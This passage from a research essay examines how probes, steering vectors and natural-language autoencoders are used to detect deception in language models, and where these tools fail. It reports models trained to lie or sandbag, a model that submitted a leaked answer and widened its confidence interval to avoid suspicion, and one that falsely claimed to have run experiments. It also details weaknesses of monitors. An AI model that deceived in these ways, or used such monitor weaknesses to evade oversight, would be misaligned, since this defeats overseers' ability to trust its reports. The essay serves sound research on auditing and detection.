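signal-to-noise ratio = |μ|² / (variance of the first group + variance of the second group)

where μ is the difference between the two groups' averages. The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly steering along μ changed the model's preferences. In artificial data with a known true direction, it also closely tracked how near μ was to that direction.

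The ratio is useful for spotting a vector that will fail, but the researchers computed it on one half of each dataset and measured steering on the other half. It therefore measures how cleanly a direction separates the examples in the dataset used. If all of an auditor's examples of lying come from role-play, a role-play direction could have an excellent ratio.

### How wide a claim does the evidence support?

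Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that many failures in new contexts are predictable, because the original claim was broader than its evidence. They sort claims into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For refusal, the levels are:

- Association: certain activations go together with refusals.
- Intervention: changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, under the conditions tested.
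- Counterfactual: on this particular prompt, where the model gave a harmful answer, a certain change would have made it refuse.

Evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next. For example, a steering vector that produces refusals shows that researchers can control refusal. To say that the model has a refusal variable, they need further evidence, such as transfer to other kinds of input, effects confined to refusal, and interventions that combine correctly with the model's other computations. Even a claim at the right level may be too broad, because several explanations can fit the same interventions.

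In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. One common pattern was to generalise from a single type of input. The researchers attribute these mismatches mainly to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are wrong.

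Success in new contexts helps show that a variable is natural only if those contexts add a kind of variation that was missing before. Suppose one of two iron filings is magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up won't reveal the difference, however often someone does it, but a magnet will. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always change together in a dataset, no amount of that data can separate a sentiment variable from a topic variable.

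Some researchers build the range of a claim into the definition of causal abstraction. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, distinguish abstractions that hold in one environment, in a chosen set of environments, or in every possible environment. An environment here is a probability distribution over the outside conditions that feed into the two causal models. They measure the error of a translation τ over a set of environments A as

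error(τ) = max over environments in A of the average over interventions i of D(τ(low-level model under i), high-level model under ω(i))

where D measures how far apart the two resulting distributions are. Averaging over environments could hide one in which the abstraction fails badly, but taking the maximum exposes it.

Testing every environment would take unlimited data, so Felekis and colleagues take A to be all environments within a distance ε of the observed one, measured with a relative of the earth mover's distance. With ε = 0, the abstraction has to hold only for the observed environment. A larger ε makes the claim stronger, because the abstraction has to hold for more environments. They report that abstractions trained this way hold up better than earlier ones when the environment shifts.

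The theory covers causal models with additive noise and focuses mainly on linear maps. Choosing ε works better for gradual drift than for a change of topic. A switch from role-play to business email could fall far outside any reasonable ε, so an auditor would have to add business email to the set explicitly.

### Choosing the test contexts

No finite set of contexts can rule out every false variable. For any set of contexts a researcher has tested, we can define a variable that matches hers in all of them, and so passes every test she has run, but differs everywhere else. Grue, for example, matches green until a chosen date and differs after it.

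What she can do is name the rival variables that worry her and find inputs on which they disagree with hers. Suppose an auditor has a candidate variable for lying, but all the lies in her data come from long role-play prompts in French. She should add two kinds of prompt:

- Lies in short English prompts without role-play. A variable for role-play, length or French would miss these, as would one that tracks only lies told in role-play.
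- Honest answers in long French role-plays. A variable for "lying or role-playing" would wrongly flag these.

A few examples of each kind would be more useful than thousands of additional lies from French role-plays. If her variable fails on them, she can change one feature at a time to find out which one the variable was tracking.

Researchers can also test a variable by changing things that shouldn't affect it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) suggests that researchers may be able to predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar data from what leaves its internal states unchanged, although it also calls detecting failures of generalization an unsolved challenge. Paraphrases and translations can show that a variable is too sensitive to wording, but they can't show that it tracks role-play, because the role-play is still there after the wording changes.

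### What a failure can mean

A failure in a new context doesn't prove that a variable was false, because a real mechanism may work only within a limited range, as the spring does. It may also have a different role outside that range. In the bracket experiment, the attention of some heads had depended on how the string ended. On the test strings, a quarter of these heads instead consistently picked out the positions that break the nesting rule.

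The effect of removing a mechanism can also depend on the context. Spreading attention evenly lowered the bracket models' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the test strings. The correlation between the two effects was 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup mechanisms compensate on familiar inputs and become unreliable on new ones. A researcher who tested only familiar inputs would have wrongly concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

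To interpret a failure, a researcher should look at what the model itself does in the new context.

| Result in the new context | Possible explanations |
|---|---|
| The variable fails and the model makes new mistakes | The mechanism is real but isn't running here |
| The variable fails but the model behaves as before | The variable was never what the model used, its direction has changed, or a backup has taken over |
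| Reading works but changing has no effect | Later layers don't use the variable here |
| Changing works but reading gives wrong labels | The probe's cut-off needs adjusting, or the probe relied on something else |

She can then repeat the search in the new context. If the search finds a different direction, she can match the scales of the two directions, then copy values from the old direction in familiar runs to the new direction in unfamiliar runs. If the outputs change as the algorithm predicts, the model probably uses the same variable in both contexts but encodes it differently.

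The first row of the table can even count in a variable's favour. Counterfactual simulation works because the usual variable tends to be missing or garbled on inputs that the model gets wrong. A variable that appears and disappears with the behaviour it is supposed to explain is more likely to be natural than one that a probe can read everywhere. Such a variable may still be unreliable for detecting deception, because a model could deceive its user through a different mechanism in contexts where the variable plays no part. Probes for deception have missed lies in new contexts.

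## How do searches for a deception direction go wrong?

A deception direction is a direction in a model's activations that should show when the model is deceiving someone. Researchers need examples of deception to find one, but language models seldom deceive on their own in ways that anyone can confirm. So many searches start with a model that has been told to be dishonest.

### Building a probe from two prompts

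Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the usual recipe:

1. Take a short statement of fact, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
2. Feed it to the model twice, as if the model had written it. One copy follows the prompt "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." In the other prompt, "honest" becomes "deceptive".
3. Record the activation at each word or word fragment of the statement, except the last five, which might reveal whether the statement is true.
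4. Train a linear probe to tell which of the two prompts came first.
5. To score a new response, average the probe's output over its words.

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced this kind of probe in 2025. They tested it on cases very different from statements about whales, such as a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety test. Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999.

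A direction with a high AUROC can still make a poor monitor, because AUROC measures only how well it ranks responses, and a monitor also needs a cut-off. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses with a cut-off meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) repeated the work and found that the released code had set the cut-off using the scores of single words instead of each response's average score. Correcting this left the AUROC unchanged but reduced the share caught in a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

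*AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detects false statements by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.979. At a cut-off that flagged 1% of neutral turns, however, the probe caught only 18.9% of the runs that contained such statements. The probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as that model processed transcripts produced by Gemini. Its AUROC therefore shows that GLM's activations distinguish deceptive text from other text, but it is not evidence about Gemini's internal state.

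The recipe has a more basic weakness in step 4. The label is "the deceptive prompt came first", and the model tells no lies in the training data because the researchers supplied every statement. They have to hope that being told to lie and lying look alike inside the model. When a model writes its own answers, one can at least measure how often the two labels agree. Jayabahu derives a formula for cases in which the deceptive prompt calls for a lie:

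agreement = ½ [(1 − h) + d]

Here h is how often the model lies after the honest prompt, and d is how often it lies after the deceptive one. For a model that always obeys, h is 0 and d is 1, so the labels always agree and no amount of data can separate them. One Llama model had h = 0.118 and d = 0.688, so the labels agreed 78.5% of the time, and the cases where it disobeyed can help separate them.

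Jayabahu tested whether probes for the instruction also detected lies, using cases where a Gemma model disobeyed the instruction. Only two of the five instruction wordings produced enough of these cases for a comparison. At the last layer, the AUROC for actual lying was 0.607 with one wording and 0.080 with the other, so the second probe nearly always ranked lies below truthful answers.

### The truth, or the answer called for?

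Jayabahu's main experiment is a game whose cases can all be listed. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for instance by stating that an access flag is set to 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Each prompt sets a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so a probe can't succeed just by reading which letter comes next.

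| Who asks | The truth | The answer called for |
|---|---|---|
| ally | 0 | 0 |
| ally | 1 | 1 |
| rival | 0 | 1 |
| rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on the two ally rows, where the model should be honest. In those rows, the truth and the answer the model should give are identical. A probe for either would be trained on the same activations with the same labels, so the two probes would be the same. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

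In the rival rows the two labels are opposites. AUROC is the share of positive-negative pairs that the probe ranks correctly, with ties counting as half. If the label is the truth, the positive case is the one with bit 1. If the label is the answer called for, it is the one with bit 0. Every pair that counts for one label therefore counts against the other, and

AUROC(truth) + AUROC(answer called for) = 1

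Suppose the probe gives 0.2 and 0.6 to two rival trials with bit 1, and 0.5 and 0.9 to two with bit 0. The trial with bit 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs, 0.6 against 0.5, so the probe's AUROC is 0.25 for the truth and 0.75 for the answer called for. The two AUROCs sum to one for any model, because the two labels are always opposite on rival trials.

Jayabahu then trained Gemma-2-9B, a small language model, with rewards for honesty to allies and for lying to rivals. After training, it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, the truth probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. The same probe scores 0.994 if the label is the answer the rewards called for instead of the truth. The low score does not show that the model had learned to hide or discard the truth, because a linear probe could still read it from the same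 activations. When Jayabahu trained a probe on ally and rival trials together, with the truth as the label, it scored 1.000 on those activations in all three runs.

The mixed probe can't have computed the truth from who was asking and which answer the game called for. The truth is 1 when "an ally asks" and "the answer called for is 1" are both true or both false, and no weighted sum of those two facts can express that, just as no direction carried B2 in the matching-pairs circuit.

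"The answer called for" resembles grue because it equals the truth in the cases examined and the opposite of the truth elsewhere. Yet the model has to compute it to reply, and needs it most at the last layer. The ally-trained probe may therefore have found a natural variable that was mislabeled.

This doesn't always happen. After reward training, a Llama and a Mistral model each gave rivals one fixed answer, whatever the bit was. Probes trained on their ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 at identifying the true bit on rival trials. Ally trials fit both readings, and which one a probe follows on other trials depends on the model. Because a fixed answer is wrong for about half of random bits, these two models also appeared to lie to rivals about half the time.

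### Limits of the secret-bit game

The improvement from 0.006 to 1.000 could come partly from the larger training set. The mixed probe had 700 training examples and the ally-trained probe had about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare them with equal numbers. The mixed probe also needed correctly labeled rival trials, and someone monitoring a model that has not yet been caught lying may have none.

Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a retained copy of the prompt. In another version of the game, the model has to work the bit out, for instance from a prompt where one queue holds 74 items, another holds 21, and the bit is 1 if the first holds fewer. In a Gemma model instructed to lie to rivals, a mixed probe was no better than guessing up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay is evidence against simple copying, but this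 model lied to rivals only 54.5% of the time, and three attempts to train a reliable liar in this version with rewards failed.

The experiments also don't settle whether the model uses the direction. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 in 1,000 answers truthful. In a model instructed to lie, the ally-trained direction changed the answers more than the mixed one did, although it tracked the truth less well. Each of these tests pushed every trial the same way, so they can't distinguish a general push towards answering "1" from a push towards the truth.

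### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers who compare prompts or versions of a model often train a new probe for each. If the scores differ, either the model's activations or the probe may have changed.

Jayabahu gave one Llama model 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals, from a mild hint to a demand to lie every time. Jayabahu trained one probe on the ally trials of a single version and applied it unchanged to the other 14, then also refitted a probe to the ally trials of each version. On rival trials, the frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000, while the refitted probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000. From the refitted probes alone, it would look as if some instructions had reversed the model's representation of the truth.

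The gap was largest for one version of the instruction, where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same trials. Both had been 100% accurate on held-out ally trials. Differences in the model's behaviour do not explain the spread, because two versions made the model lie to rivals about 80% of the time, yet their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

Freezing the probe isn't always better than refitting it. Jayabahu trained mixed probes on the game with a stated bit, then froze them and applied them to the game with an inferred bit. Their scores fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu recommends reporting both frozen and refitted scores before attributing a difference to the model.

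### Lying, obeying and playing a part

A truth probe can also track obedience. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 15 personas who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They collected false answers from models playing these personas and correct answers from the same models acting as ordinary assistants.

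At first, each answer followed the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the persona prompt. The researchers then placed both answers after the same persona prompt. In a separate obedience test, the model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. The table gives AUROCs for ranking correct answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

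| Training data for the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the persona prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest prompts before the same facts | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, plus questions with orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

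The last row is the researchers' own probe. Its training data include questions that the model is told to answer incorrectly, with both possible answers labelled true or false. This separates truth from obedience, much as adding rival trials did in the secret-bit game. The perfect score on the obedience test is unsurprising, since the researchers designed the data for it. The score of 0.976 is better evidence because the training data contained no personas.

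Other confusions still remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar checks, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Nobody has identified the cause.

A probe can also learn the vocabulary of its prompts. Jayabahu wrote five pairs of honest and deceptive instructions. Four pairs used contrasting words such as "truth" and "falsehood", and the fifth avoided them. When tested on the fifth pair, a probe trained on the first four detected the deceptive instruction with an AUROC of only 0.404 at layer 8, but 0.991 at layer 24. The probe seems to have learned little more than word choice from the early layers, and something closer to the instruction's meaning from the later ones.

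### Is there one kind of deception to find?

Natarajan and colleagues trained about 2,000 probes to learn which design choices matter. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC in Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% in Llama 3.3 70B. In Gemma, the choice of layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5%, and the choice of words to read 0.6%.

They then wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The usual probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe across all ten datasets averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe from the list separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

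The larger gain is an upper estimate, because the researchers picked each winner after seeing its score on that dataset. When they chose a winner on half of a dataset, it came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% for a random choice among 16. On artificial examples of a known kind, the matching probe beat the usual one in 12 of 16 cases. Matching seems to help, though less dependably than one would expect from the 0.108. Cooney and colleagues also tried the more varied training data on 31 models and found no overall benefit. Median accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

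Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intent to deceive, because changing the prompts matters so much more than changing the facts. The same result would appear if each probe partly learned the wording of its own prompts. A third possibility is that the usual probe reacts when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie. The researchers suggest this to explain an example in which a model plays a Boeing spokesperson and an airline executive asks whether the company knew about a software fault. The usual probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe built from prompts about overt lies did not.

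Lying under instruction may also differ from lying without it. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B, using "spontaneous" scenarios that gave the model a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so. The directions for the two settings had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrications and 0.435 for omissions, compared with about 0.011 expected by chance. A cosine of 0.519 means that about 27% of one direction's squared length lies along the other, so the directions share a component but mostly differ.

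| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| instructed deception | instructed deception | 1.000 |
| spontaneous deception | instructed deception | 0.999 |
| spontaneous deception | spontaneous deception | 0.981 |
| instructed deception | spontaneous deception | 0.918 |

Researchers commonly train probes on instructed lies and then use them to monitor for spontaneous ones, but probes transfer less well in this direction than in the reverse. Transfer was even weaker when the probe had to classify the kind of deception, with a probe trained on instructed examples recognising only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications.

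Steering mostly showed the opposite pattern. On spontaneous prompts, adding the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, while adding the spontaneous direction raised it only to 45.9. Steering worked best with a direction taken from the last word of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception scored only 0.604. So knowing which direction best controls deception does little to show which one best detects it. Luikham studied one model in artificial scenarios and used another AI model to judge which responses were deceptive.

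If the settings share a component, a probe that uses only that component might transfer better. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked for a shared component in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes on role-playing scenarios and split the activations into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. A probe on the full activations scored 0.706 on reports that hid insider trading and 0.606 on deliberate underperformance. Using only about 15 well-chosen principal components raised the scores to about 0.93 and 0.83, close to those of probes trained on the test scenarios.

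The components that the original probe relied on most didn't transfer, and seemed to reflect surface features of the role-plays. But finding the ones that did required labelled examples from the new scenarios. When a language model chose components from written descriptions alone, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662, which recovered most of the gain in one case and a quarter of it in the other. Yoo and Skapars didn't test whether the probed model uses any of these components.

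### Training a detector on many kinds of falsehood

Some models deceive because of their training rather than a prompt. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as doing badly on maths questions in English, and to deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5. The usual probe's median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models. The median for a probe that reads the model's reply to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A badly placed cut-off caused part of the usual probe's drop, since its AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, fell only to 0.75.

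A newer detector does much better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of which contain a falsehood. In nearly all of those, the falsehood contradicts a well-known fact or something earlier in the transcript, so labeling it doesn't require guessing what the model believes. Their strongest detector is a small neural network that reads many layers and words at once.

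The detector was tested on two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one is lying, so they can't be distinguished by the text alone. The detector separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. With a cut-off set on familiar data, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

This is strong evidence that narrow training data caused many earlier failures, but weaker evidence for a single deception direction, because a flexible detector can learn several kinds of falsehood separately. The two models also had different training, so a detector could succeed by detecting that a goal is familiar from the model's training, even though nothing in the detector's own training data rewards this.

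### Examples that may not be deception

All of these scores assume that the test examples have the right labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers often can't be sure. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve an outcome. Several simpler behaviours produce the same text:

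- Reflex. A model fine-tuned to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.
- Role-play. In one test, the model plays a secret service agent who has to reassure the President after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote its reply with stage directions, including a description of its posture, as if writing fiction.
- Changed belief. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was another company's model, Qwen, it was very hard to talk out of that identity. If Gemini had come to believe it, its answer was false but honest.

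Researchers can try to tell these apart by changing the scenario and checking whether the model's behaviour depends on what its listener believes. They also have to decide what they want to detect. Von Klinski and colleagues deliberately count a persona's falsehoods as lies, because users read the same false statement either way. Smith and colleagues regard the same kind of case as ambiguous. Each choice suits a different purpose, but a probe trained under one can appear to fail when tested under the other.

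Labelling errors can also mislead these searches. One public test uses dangerous biology questions and labels a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly in harmless contexts. Cooney and colleagues had another AI model check the labels for Llama 3.3 70B, and its labels differed for 34% of the answers marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. They also examined an earlier model that was trained to secretly believe its user is female. In new situations it assumed the user was male 23% of the time, so it may not be lying when it denies knowing the user's gender.

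### When the model changes after the search

A probe that works on one version of a model may fail on the next. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested this with probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusals, but not deception. Duan kept the probes fixed and updated the models. Storing the weights with fewer bits lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more for at most 3.3% of the probes, while fine-tuning did so for between 43% and 54%. Probes for private information were the most fragile and those for refusals the most stable.

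When a probe stopped working, the information it read was usually still present but encoded differently. Duan restored all 111 probes that needed repair by realigning the activations, without any new labels. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports a similar result for models still in training, where probes decayed almost to chance within 1,500 further steps. Fitting a map between the old and new versions' activations on the same inputs restored the probes in all nine cases, but a rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance.

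Realignment makes a probe detect in the new model whatever it detected in the old one, so a probe that responded to role-play will still respond to it.

### Telling the errors apart

A low score in a new setting can have any of four causes, and each leaves different signs:

- Wrong label: the examples don't show deception, or another variable fits them equally well. The probe can score perfectly on held-out examples of the same sort, so the error stays hidden until someone rechecks the examples or adds cases on which the two variables differ.
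- Several kinds treated as one: the labels are right, but the probe has met only some kinds of deception. A new probe trained on the missed kind succeeds, often along a different direction.
- Prompt artefact: the probe responds to an instruction or its wording. Its score changes when the prompt changes, even if the answer stays the same.
- Shift after further training: the probe fails on the very inputs that it handled correctly in the earlier version of the model.

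## Which tests would protect a safety audit?

A safety audit is an examination of a model, often before its release, in which people look for signs that it could cause harm. An auditor might use a deception direction to support any of four claims:

- This output is deceptive. She needs correctly labelled examples of the kind of deception she has in mind, honest examples that resemble them, a fixed cut-off, and a false-alarm rate measured on ordinary use. She doesn't need to show that the model uses the direction, because a reliable symptom is enough.
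- The model shows no deception. She needs to know how many cases she examined and what share of lies the detector would have caught, for every kind of lie that matters. The model also has to behave in the audit as it does in use.
- This direction causes the behaviour. She needs interventions, and comparisons with copying the whole state and with pushing along an irrelevant direction.
- This version is more honest than the last. She needs the same inputs for both versions and a detector whose score means the same thing in both.

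Supporting a claim that a model does not deceive takes a lot of data. Suppose a model deceives in 1 case out of 10,000 and the detector catches 95% of deceptions. An auditor who examines 10,000 cases has a 39% chance of catching none, since (1 − 0.000095)^10,000 ≈ 0.39. She needs about 31,500 cases to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Even a perfect lie detector would miss a model that does harm without lying. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes this problem.

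Comparing probe scores between two versions of a model can also mislead, because a gap may reflect how reliably each version does the task. In the secret-bit game, Jayabahu found that a truth probe fitted to honest contexts had an AUROC of 0.000 on a Llama model trained with rewards for lying to rivals, but at least 0.985 on one only instructed to lie. The two kinds of deception seemed to differ inside the model, but the instructed model also lied less reliably. When Jayabahu compared pairs from other model families that behaved identically, always telling allies the truth and always lying to rivals, the difference in probe scores disappeared.

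### How laboratories use internal directions

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes a system card for each major model, which reports the results of its safety tests. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic described experiments with interpretability methods as practical tools for its alignment assessment, the part of the audit that looks for harmful goals and habits. Two months later, in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic described using SAE features to monitor training on a larger scale than before:

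1. Use pairs of contrasting examples to find features for a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly).
2. Record the highest value of each feature in each transcript.
3. Flag a transcript if that value is in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.
4. Have a Claude model group the flagged transcripts, and discard groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction.
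5. Have people review the most worrying groups.

In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for files related to how its task was scored. Anthropic separately investigated a case in which the model accidentally saw the answer to its task, submitted it without saying so, and widened its confidence interval to avoid suspicion. No worrying feature was active when the model wrote the query that exposed the answer. Features for cheating and for avoiding suspicion became active only afterwards, so they were less likely to be responding to the general topic.

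Anthropic presents these transcripts as case studies and gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the monitoring. The case studies are good evidence that the features can be used to find transcripts worth reading, which is a weaker claim than any of the four above.

By September 2026 Anthropic was relying on a different tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two releases of the same model, describes an investigation that used an NLA. Part of the NLA turns an activation into an English explanation, and another part tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation. A Claude model reads the explanations alongside transcripts and looks for places where the explanations differ from what the audited model wrote. People then review groups of findings.

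In one example, the model could not run code but reported that one of its strategies for a computer game "wins decisively" in its runs. The explanations of its activations at those words included "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment". The activations came from an early snapshot of the model, so the finding may not apply to the released version.

An NLA doesn't require anyone to choose a deception direction in advance, but its explanations need validation too. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a successful reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, and the text may still describe it wrongly. Flexible alignment maps have a similar problem.

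In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that the usual training makes explanations more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Tests on audit tasks are therefore more informative than reconstruction scores. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built several such tests, including one for catching a silent fabrication. Performance on all of their tests improved early in training, but longer training could make it worse on some of the audit tasks.

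Auditors can't easily tell how often these tools are right about a commercial model, because nobody has a list of its hidden behaviors. An auditing game solves this by having one team build the models and another audit them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), some models sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did badly on evaluations. Deception probe scores were strongly elevated for one sandbagging model, Cedar, across many evaluations. On two other models, Baobab and Oak, harmless habits such as overusing double negatives caused many false alarms. The auditors could see the cause but had no clean way to correct for it.

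As a positive control, the auditors also told models to sandbag, checked whether the probes responded, and disregarded those that didn't. This takes little effort and is an effective way to find broken probes, but a probe that detects instructed sandbagging may still miss sandbagging that the model wasn't told to do.

System cards also compare model versions. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge model rates whether awareness of being tested shaped the model's behaviour. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The main criticism is that Anthropic hardly estimates the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour. If Anthropic fitted its interpretability tools separately to each model, part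 of the increase could also come from the tools, as happened with Jayabahu's refitted probes.

The broadest claims in a safety audit are that a problem is absent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this claim on an alignment assessment, experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, and an analysis of the training that these models received. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A deception direction could strengthen only the alignment assessment.

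### How many alarms are right?

Suppose that 100 out of a million outputs are deceptive, and that a detector catches 95% of the deceptive outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It gives 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so the share of alarms that are right is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%

Fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is correct. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need about 840 hours to check them all. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about 1 in 10,500 honest outputs while still catching 95% of the deceptive ones.

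A stricter cut-off doesn't always make alarms more reliable. The probe in *AgentDecept* caught 56.8% of the runs with false statements at a cut-off that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at one that flagged 1%. The stricter cut-off halved the false alarms but lost two-thirds of the correct ones. If we treat runs and turns as the same unit and again assume 100 deceptive cases in a million, 0.28% of alarms are right at the looser cut-off and 0.19% at the stricter one. The real shares would probably be lower still, since a run has many turns in which a false alarm can occur.

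The same detector is much more useful where deception is common. If 1 transcript in 10 is deceptive, about 91% of the transcripts flagged by a detector with 95% detection and 1% false alarms are deceptive. This favours using it on transcripts that already look suspicious. Anthropic applied its NLA mostly to transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had flagged. But such an investigation rarely covers deception that the monitoring missed.

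A second detector also helps if it makes different mistakes. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, it would keep about 90 of the 95 correct alarms and 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be right. But if both detectors respond to role-play, the second removes few false alarms.

In the Mythos Preview audit, Anthropic used both a probe and text explanations of activations to look for awareness of being tested. The two methods agreed only weakly, and Anthropic had more confidence in the transcripts that both flagged. Weak agreement is hard to interpret, though, because it could mean that the methods make different mistakes or that one of them measures something else.

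### The tests and the known errors

The table compares the four tests with the errors that researchers have found in deception probes. The last row instead describes a real trait that exists only in the audited model, and a good test should accept it.

| Error | Interventions stay within the distribution | Sparsity and short description | Agreement across seeds and models | New contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
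| Wrong label | Misses: role-play produces natural activations too | Misses: "role-play" can be as short a rule as "lying" | Misses: every rerun uses the same labels | Catches, if some cases separate lying from role-play |
| Several kinds treated as one | Misses: every kind of deception can produce natural activations | Catches some: separate features may appear, though one kind may also split | Misses: the same examples leave out the same kinds | Catches, if the new cases include a missing kind |
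| Prompt artefact | Misses: the prompt itself produces the activation | Misses: a single telltale word makes a short rule | Misses: every run uses the same prompts | Catches, if the prompt changes and the answer doesn't |
| Shift after further training | Usually misses: the new activations are natural for the new version | Misses: the old direction takes no more bits to state | Catches, if one compares versions, but may wrongly reject a variable that has only changed direction | Misses, unless the auditor also reruns familiar inputs on the new version |
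| None: a real trait of this model alone | Wrongly rejects, if testing the trait requires an unnatural combination of values | Wrongly rejects, if the trait is too rare to justify the bits it takes to describe | Wrongly rejects: other models lack the trait | Wrongly rejects, if the trait appears only in narrow conditions |

Testing in new contexts catches the most errors, but every entry in that column depends on a condition. In the sandbagging game, testing Baobab on more questions would probably have produced more of the same false alarms. The auditors needed both honest and sandbagged answers, each with and without double negatives.

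### A trait that only one model has

Auditors want to know what is wrong with a particular model. If an error in one training run taught a model to hide its mistakes, models from other runs may not do this. A rule that accepts only variables shared across runs would then reject the one the auditor needs to find.

Agreement between models can be evidence against the correct interpretation of a direction. Suppose a direction for a trait peculiar to the audited model would turn up in another company's model 5% of the time, while a role-play direction produced by the auditor's labels would turn up 75% of the time. Finding the direction in the other model then divides the odds that it represents the peculiar trait by 15, and failing to find it multiplies those odds by 3.8.

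Even an unusual trait seems to rely on common abilities. For example, a model that hides its mistakes has to keep track of what its user knows, and other capable models probably do this too. Agreement between models would then confirm only the common ability, without showing that the audited model uses it to deceive.

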